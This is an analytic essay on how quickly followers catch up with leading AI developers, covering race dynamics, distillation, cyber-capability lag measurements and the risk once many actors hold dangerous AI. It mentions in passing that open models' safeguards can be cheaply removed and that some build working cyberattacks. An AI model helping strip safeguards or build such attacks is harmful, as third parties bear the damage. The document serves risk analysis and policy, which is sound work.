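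The Chinese government has its own reasons to encourage this. In a joint November report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China write that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also say that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and survive on state investment funds and subsidised computing. If so, the ordinary commercial limits on giving a product away constrain these companies only weakly.

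The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* says that spreading cheap models through factories, logistics and robotics has a further benefit, because data from their use helps improve the next models. This is plausible for Chinese factories that share their data with a developer. But the developer gets no usage data from a foreign company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers.

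Companies often change their minds about open weights. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that openness protects privacy, lets many people check a model for faults and brings in outside improvements. Less than two years later, Epoch AI noted reports that Meta's next generation of models would be closed, followed by a plan to offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba has released most of its models openly since mid-2024 but kept the best ones closed. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason.

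These reversals make sense if openness is mainly a way for companies that are behind to compete. A company with few users gains attention by giving its model away and loses little revenue. Once it has a model people would pay for, giving that model away would lose more revenue, as Alibaba's practice suggests. But charging for a model gets harder when a competitor's similar free model becomes popular, which is consistent with Baidu's change.

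A single company can end the window. If five followers can build a dangerous model and four keep it closed, the fifth can still make it permanently available to everyone. According to the House chairmen, an American developer judged in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good at building cyberattacks as a model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They add that a user can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

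### American companies that use Chinese models

The House chairmen investigated three American companies. In an April 2026 letter to Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee quoted him as saying that he chose Alibaba's Qwen over American models because it is "fast and cheap". According to details from the investigation in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

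DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned about the Moonshot model only when an independent developer recognised it.

Investigators selected these three companies, so the sample doesn't show how common the practice is. Usage rankings also suggest that Chinese models are widely used. They lead on the platforms Hugging Face and OpenRouter, according to The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*. But Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter's figures are misleading because most Claude users, for example, don't reach it through that site. Spending figures don't show how common the practice is either, since Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid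 the Chinese developers nothing.

That last fact weakens the idea that American adoption finances the followers. A developer whose best-known customers pay nothing must find its income elsewhere, and the chairmen report that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But adoption still helps capability spread, because each company that adapts a downloaded model trains engineers who can run and alter open weights, and gains a reason to oppose limits on releasing them. A model can also be hard to trace once somebody has modified and renamed it, as products like Composer 2 show.

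### Staff and suppliers

Epoch AI observes that researchers often leave companies with a lot of compute for companies with less, such as OpenAI for the French developer Mistral AI, and take their know-how with them. Researchers also move in the other direction, so these moves help leading companies as well as followers.

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading labs, earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Chinese labs trying to catch up may therefore gain less from returning staff than new American start-ups gain from people who leave nearby labs. China still has many trained researchers, however. EconoTimes cites a sample of papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in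 which 41 per cent of the authors worked in China and 34 per cent in the United States.

Economists have measured how much companies in general benefit from each other's research. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent. The estimate covers every way knowledge spreads, not only job changes, and market value is a poor measure of technical progress. The effect is real but too small to suggest that followers get most of the leader's research for free.

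Suppliers also spread know-how, even if no researcher changes jobs. The House chairmen found that American firms sell Chinese AI laboratories labelled training data, which consists of examples that people have marked with the correct answers. A supplier that works for several developers can learn what kinds of data each one wants.

### Rewards for releasing first

Epoch AI says AI companies are not yet profitable mainly because of research costs. Unprofitable companies depend on investors, who can judge a released model much more easily than one they only hear about. Customers add to the pressure because they can leave quickly. DoorDash told the committees that it could stop using Chinese models in most of its products almost immediately. If customers of closed models can switch as easily, a developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose sales to one that does not.

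Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ (the Greek letter mu) measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When µ is small, cutting safety is an effective way to win.
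- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

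If there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains *d* × *s*. But the cut also adds a risk *d* of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of *d*/2. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 1/2, so both teams choose that level, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

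Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, and the leader has 0.7 and the follower 0.4. The follower gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would accept almost any risk to win. The leader is secure only when the follower would have to give up all its safety just to draw level, which happens when the leader's safety equals the gap between them, 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. If the follower copies some of the leader's work and rises to 0.6, the gap falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chance of disaster with full information is 67 per cent.

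The formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases. "Private" means that each team knows only its own capability.

| Case | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams raise the risk in these cases, while less enmity and a larger role for skill lower it. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability. A team that doesn't know its position chooses a moderate level of safety to suit the average case. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to match the risks the rival might take. Once teams know their own capability, learning their rivals' as well can lower the risk, as in the table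 when *e* = 0.5, or raise it, as when µ = 2.

Adding teams does not always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, only the weak teams take big risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With *e* = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

The high numbers come from assuming that the first AI decides everything, so a losing team gets only what it gains from the winner's success. They also depend on assuming that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, that the teams cannot make agreements, and that no regulator or customer punishes a careless team. If any of these assumptions is false, the race is less dangerous than the table suggests. Ordinary business rivals probably also have an *e* well below 1, since losing a market is far less bad for a company than a catastrophe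 that kills its staff. Between states that each regard the other's victory as a disaster, *e* could be much closer to 1.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. Its teams know the true risk and weigh it correctly, whereas real developers may underestimate it. The model also ends when the winner builds its AI. In the argument about diffusion, the window for a pivotal act opens at that point, because a careful winner still has to deal with every team that finishes later.

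Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and sharing discoveries to build trust. Sharing could lower the enmity between teams, *e*, but it also narrows the leader's gap. With full information, the leader's safety is the gap divided by *e*, so halving both would leave safety unchanged. A merger avoids this problem because it removes a competitor instead of bringing one closer.

### Rewards for secrecy and reliability

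The same companies also make money by keeping some capability to themselves. Alibaba holds back its best models, and the chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced ones. Anthropic has a clear financial reason to stop distillation, and in October 2026 it reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes. These are the company's own early results, and distillers will look for ways around the safeguards. The burden on honest customers seems small, though some had to update their software and the safeguards could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases.

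Copying might even slow the leaders down, because a leader would have less reason to spend billions on the next model if rivals could get the results of its research without paying for it. Epoch AI raises this possibility but sees little sign of it so far, because followers still have to pay for many experiments of their own.

Buyers care whether a product works. The committees' letter to Airbnb cites an October 2025 Bloomberg report in which Chesky said OpenAI's tools were not ready for a link between Airbnb's app and ChatGPT. OpenAI was well ahead of most competitors but still did not get that customer at the time. Companies are also slower to switch once they have built a model deeply into their systems. DoorDash estimated that replacing one such model would take six months, and that delay gives a dependable supplier some protection from rivals who release earlier.

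These rewards work against the race model's assumption that safety work only slows developers down, because some of it also makes a product better. A model that follows instructions accurately is both easier to sell and less likely to cause an accident. But customers pay for the kinds of reliability they can see. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, as saying that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start. His claim is too broad for a company like Airbnb, which runs Qwen on American servers and so greatly reduces the risk of sending its users' data to China. It is more accurate for risks to third parties. Airbnb soon notices if its assistant gives guests wrong answers, but it has little commercial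 reason to find out whether the same model would help a stranger attack a hospital.

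## How far behind the leader its followers are

Publication and commerce keep followers close to the leader. According to premise 2 of the argument, they are between a few months and two years behind. Researchers can now check this for existing models by comparing leaders' and followers' scores on the same tests. Most compare the best closed model with the best open-weight one.

### Looking back and looking forward

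The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), illustrates the difference with the first reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025. That gap of 4.3 months was open models' backward-looking lag in January and their forward-looking lag in September.

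The interval is the same, but nobody could have known it in September. By January the forward-looking lag was unknown again, because OpenAI had released the full o1 and announced its successor, o3. Researchers can measure the backward-looking lag as soon as a follower releases a model, but they can only forecast the forward-looking lag, because it depends on a model that does not exist yet.

A leader that has just built something dangerous needs to know how long it will be before others have the same capability. How far followers have lagged in the past is a good guide to this only if the gap stays about the same size.

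### Measurements of general ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the index assigns each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, and each AI model a capability *C*. It predicts a score of 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise beyond that. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit the known results, so it can compare models that took different tests.

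In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long the best open models took to match the scores of the best closed ones. Since January 2023 the lag had averaged 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch AI summarised as about three months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024 and stayed level until OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

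Epoch AI used a different method for its May 2026 estimate of four months. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This rule can understate the gap, since an open model that is probably still a little worse can count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average gap rose to six months.

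The index suggests a figure at the upper end. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because the two estimates use different rules and cover different periods.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler method and a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. It counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as an open-weight model and the day the developer published the open model's weights. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November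 2026.

By 3 December that lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. A backward-looking lag grows by a day each day until a follower releases something better, so figures from release day are always the lowest. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. Closed models' lead over open ones is therefore mostly a lead over Chinese developers, with American open models about three months further behind.

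The 17-benchmark study reports the longest lags. It measures the time from when a closed model first passes a threshold on a benchmark to when an open model passes the same threshold. It covers about 110 of these intervals, with thresholds usually set every 5 percentage points. Open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions the testers keep secret. In both groups the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

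In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a single follower in depth, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open model of its day and about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

Performance on long tasks gives a shorter lag. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a human. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and finds that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. It estimates that the length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, so the lag is 4.4 months. scaling01 puts the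 doubling time at four months, which would reduce the lag to 3.2 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

### Measurements of cyber capability

A general index averages over abilities that matter little for catastrophe, such as writing or school mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag for a dangerous ability, breaking into computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag for open models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

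The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. CAISI also compared GLM-5.2's cyber ability to that of Opus 4.6, using different tests.

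The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than a model seven months older, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released.

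AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. The networks also had no defenders. But the reason for the stall hardly matters to an attacker, so the longer lag on the networks may be the better guide to when open models become useful for a complete attack. Followers that catch up are also cheaper to run. A full run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

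AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the much stronger closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of the answer came in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with GLM-5.3, the Zhipu model that worried the House chairmen. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that the model could build complete, working attacks on its own.

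In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the same model six to seven months behind on a version of Epoch AI's index built from cyber tests. The two results may well agree, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, between six and seven months before mid-October.

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers can train their models on the questions in public benchmarks, either deliberately or by failing to filter them out, and developers of open models seem to do this more. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models from April and May 2026 show how much the choice matters. The scores are percentages. The only private test is PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language.

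| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

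GLM-5.2 seems to have caught up completely on the mathematics and science tests, but these have become too easy to distinguish between models, which all score above 90 per cent. On PortBench it gets about half as many points as GPT-5.5. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench's secrecy explains only part of the weaker result, since ExploitBench is public and also shows a large gap.

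If the tests in an index are biased, the index will be too. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 found it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58 per cent of its weight to work as an agent and short programming problems. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, and in difficult mathematics it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model. Changing the tests over time creates another problem. When SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compared models from different years, it used new benchmarks for each period and scored every model relative to the best of its time.

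The methods also measure the lag differently. Suppose closed models reach a score of 60 in January and 80 in June, while the best open model stays at 50 until a new one scores 80 in August. Raschka's method gives a lag of two months, from June to August. The 17-benchmark study counts those two months and also the seven months open models took to match the score of 60. It therefore measures how long only closed models had reached each level, which is closer to what a leader planning to use its lead needs to know.

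Two other faults make the gap look larger than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions from Chinese developers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and an error in the host's setup can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checking that it could reproduce some of Zhipu's published results. The second fault is a "winner's curse". Scores depend partly on luck, so the first model to pass a threshold has often been lucky. If testers try more closed models than open ones, a lucky early pass is more likely among the closed ones.

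OpenAI paid for one of the private mathematics tests and can see most of its problems, which may have helped its models pass thresholds early. The estimate of 8 to 10 months from private tests may therefore be somewhat too long, while the estimate of 4 to 6 months from public tests is probably too short. The 17-benchmark study speculates that the gap is wider in everyday work than on any benchmark, because large closed developers learn more from paying customers. This is plausible, but the study has no data on it.

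### A forecast of the forward-looking lag

In July 2026 scaling01 predicted when Chinese developers would reach the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch AI's index at 161 by converting Anthropic's figures. Extending the trend for the best Chinese models gave a date of 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic's announcement. Moonshot's trend was steeper and gave 23 December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months. Zhipu's gave a lag of 8.8 months, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.6 to 12.5. These predicted lags are about twice the lag measured backward from Kimi K3 at the time, mainly because Mythos Preview was such a large step.

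Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have arrived ahead of that schedule. In Raschka's comparison, it scored above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had put within a point of Mythos Preview. Moonshot published the weights just under seven months after Anthropic's announcement. But Raschka used Artificial Analysis's data, where Kimi K3 had looked much stronger than on Epoch AI's index, so the comparison does not settle whether the forecast was wrong.

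Trend lines can also mislead about a single developer. In July, scaling01 read the Artificial Analysis index as showing Google falling behind the Chinese developers, with little prospect of recovery. Three months later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

### Rival closed laboratories

The next actor to build a dangerous system may be another company with a closed model, and these companies are much closer together. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Epoch AI gives them 155.3 and 155.9 points, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. Meta reached about the same level with Muse Spark on 8 April, two months after Anthropic and OpenAI.

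The same happened with cyber capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, on 23 April. AISI counts the two models among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing in 2023. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at a set of hacking puzzles. But it was clearly worse at building attacks, scoring 41 per cent on ExploitBench against 57, so Anthropic's lead in that skill was longer than sixteen days.

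In the autumn the top position changed within weeks. On 23 October Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. By 11 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record alone with 174 points (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google tied Fable 5.1 at most seven and a half weeks after Anthropic released it. Moonshot, an open-weight developer, also briefly joined this group on one measure when its Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

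Two companies that release equally good models on the same day cannot have copied them from each other's products. They must have worked in parallel, from shared earlier research and with similar amounts of money and computing power. Stopping distillation or guarding weights would therefore slow such a rival much less than it would slow the developers of open models.

### Models the public cannot compare

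All these comparisons use release dates, but a developer has a model before it releases it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview starting on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. If that version was as good as the announced one, GLM-5.3 followed it by about six and a half months instead of five. American laboratories also seem to test their models for longer before release, and scaling01 guesses this could add another month to their real lead.

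Followers also have unreleased models. Moonshot, for example, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. But the gap between unreleased and released models is probably larger for the leaders, because they have more reasons to hold a model back, including fear of misuse and the uncertain legal position of very capable models.

If leaders start to hold back their models more, followers will appear to catch up even when they do not. scaling01 suspected this in July 2026, when Kimi K3 seemed close to the best American models, and guessed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, which fits the suspicion but does not show when training ended. The bias could be largest when the lag matters most, because a company would be least likely to release a model it believed was dangerous.

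Comparing the public models of closed laboratories could understate or overstate the gap between them. If Anthropic has an unreleased model months ahead of anything OpenAI has, the race looks closer than it is, but if both have unreleased models, it may be as close as it looks. Outsiders cannot tell which is true from published scores, and the laboratories may not know each other's position either.

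### The guess of 2021

When Yudkowsky spoke of "3 months or 2 years" in 2021, two years was a realistic figure for open models, since the first successful public replication of GPT-3 took 23 months. That figure is now too long, as most recent measurements put open models two to ten months behind, depending on the test and the method. Judging by what they have released, the leading closed laboratories now match each other within weeks, so even three months is too long for the closest rivals.

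His guess was about AGI, whereas these measurements cover products from 2023 to 2026. The replication cases suggest that the lag for AGI will depend on how much new training the last step requires and how well the leader hides that step.

He expected the technology to spread first to a second developer and later to Facebook's laboratory and home hobbyists, and that order has held up better than his dates. In early 2026 the second developer arrived on the same day as the first, and Facebook's owner, Meta, followed two months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models from a year or less before.

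## What happens when many actors hold dangerous AI

If followers are only months behind, a dangerous AI capability will soon have many holders. According to premise 3, one of them then causes a catastrophe. Yudkowsky supported this partly by arguing that even if three careful groups hold back, a fourth will not. The chance that at least one holder causes a catastrophe rises with the number of holders, but it also depends heavily on how reckless they are and what defences they meet.

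### The arithmetic

Suppose *n* actors hold dangerous AI, and each independently has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster in a given year. Each actor avoids causing one with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster that year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Yearly chance per holder | 1 holder | 5 holders | 20 holders | 1,000 holders |
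|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 63% |

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, extends the formula over many years. When *p* is small, a disaster becomes as likely as not after about 0.7/(*n* × *p*) years. With five holders at 5 per cent each, that is just under three years, and with 20 holders it is about eight months. To suggest how large *n* might become, Sotos counted roughly 180,000 people who had written five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If a new technique let only 10,000 people end civilisation, and each had a yearly chance of one in ten million of doing so, the total risk would reach 1 per cent in ten years.

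Sotos counts someone as a holder only if they can obtain the weapon, deliver it and get past the defences, so better defences reduce *n*. His *p* covers accidents and incompetence as well as malice.

Nobody has measured *p* for AI, but nuclear history suggests it can be far below 5 per cent for states. If the United States and the Soviet Union had each run a 5 per cent yearly risk of starting a nuclear war, their chance of avoiding one for forty years would have been under 2 per cent. They avoided one, although Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that some scholars credit a good deal of luck.

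The superpowers' decisions also depended on each other, since each held back partly because the other could retaliate. Deterrence requires that the victim can identify the attacker and that the attacker has something to lose, so it does little against an anonymous group and nothing against an accident. Fear can also make holders more dangerous. If a surprise attack could destroy the other side's weapons, each side would have a reason to strike first.

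The holders' systems may also be all safe or all dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous to run. If it is, each of 20 holders has a 10 per cent chance of disaster each year; otherwise, none of them has any. The average risk is still 5 per cent per holder, but the chance of at least one disaster that year falls from 64 to 44 per cent. Developers who use the same published methods probably share risks in this way. But a shared flaw would also leave nobody with a safe system to use for defence.

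Holders of dangerous AI also differ in how careful they are. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) counts a holder with twice the usual risk as two holders. If 19 holders each carry an annual risk of 0.1 per cent and one carries 5 per cent, that one counts as 50 holders, and the total risk is about 7 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent without it. The window before the first careless or malicious actor gets the capability therefore matters more than the nearest follower's lag.

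Both the number of holders (*n*) and the risk from each (*p*) change over time. By Sotos's formula, if a disaster would take 20 years to become as likely as not with a fixed number of holders, it would take only about four if the number doubled every year. If five holders each start with a 5 per cent yearly risk of causing a disaster and halve that risk every year, their cumulative risk never exceeds about 40 per cent. If they never reduce it, the cumulative risk reaches 92 per cent within ten years. In the long run, whether the risk per holder keeps falling matters more than whether there are five holders or ten.

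### When the most optimistic holder decides

Well-meaning holders can cause a disaster by misjudging the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

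Suppose an action is harmful, with a value of −1, and each agent estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 97 per cent with 20. Even if the group's average estimate is excellent, the action goes ahead if the highest estimate is positive. Many Australian landowners could have released wild rabbits in 1859, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who reportedly said that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits later stripped large areas of farmland.

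An AI developer faces such a choice when deciding whether to release a model's weights or run a system that others consider too dangerous. Developers able to do this are not a random sample, because people who thought the technology too dangerous may never have learned to build it. Shared research makes developers' errors less independent, which lowers the risk, but the money they stand to make may raise all their estimates.

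Bostrom and colleagues propose that the agents share their evidence, take a vote, or require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. In one version of their example, an agent who knows that three others could act should go ahead only if its own estimate exceeds 1. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they paused research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar could agree on rules. Holders of dangerous AI can coordinate like this if they are few, know of one another and are willing to wait, but hobbyists who have downloaded the weights could hardly do so.

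The proposal has a drawback, because many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, and concede that history may not favour their principle. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its reply on the concession about history. Whether or not memory is biased, humanity survived every past mistake, so history offers little evidence about an action nobody would survive.

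### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Premise 3 also requires that one holder or a few can do enormous harm. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody knows whether the urn contains a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make, but Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not then have warned his colleagues without telling them the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In what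 Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, states might have responded to the destruction of a few cities by trying to confiscate every battery and pane of glass, using informants, raids and executions.

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

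- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody opposes.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors serve their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Under the hypothesis, a technology is dangerous in many hands if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy, so it need not be as easy to use as the imaginary bomb. If a five-person team could build one small nuclear device in a year, the threat would be grave, but most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could produce a disease capable of killing billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would fall within a few years, because a single success would be enough. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both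 sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that do not involve terrorists. Powerful actors may have strong incentives to do something destructive, as in an arms race where the side that strikes first wins. Many actors may each do a little damage that adds up, as with greenhouse gases. A technology may also carry a hidden risk, so its inventors destroy the world by accident even though they could have agreed to stop. A careless AI project could cause this kind of accident, or could result from a race in which the developer knows the risk but fears that a rival will go first.

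Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards anything like easy nukes and warns against relying too much on governance. Even if some technology is a black ball, AI may not be. A vulnerability can also close when an affordable defence arrives, so the danger from AI depends on whether defences can arrive in time.

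### Spending the lag on defence

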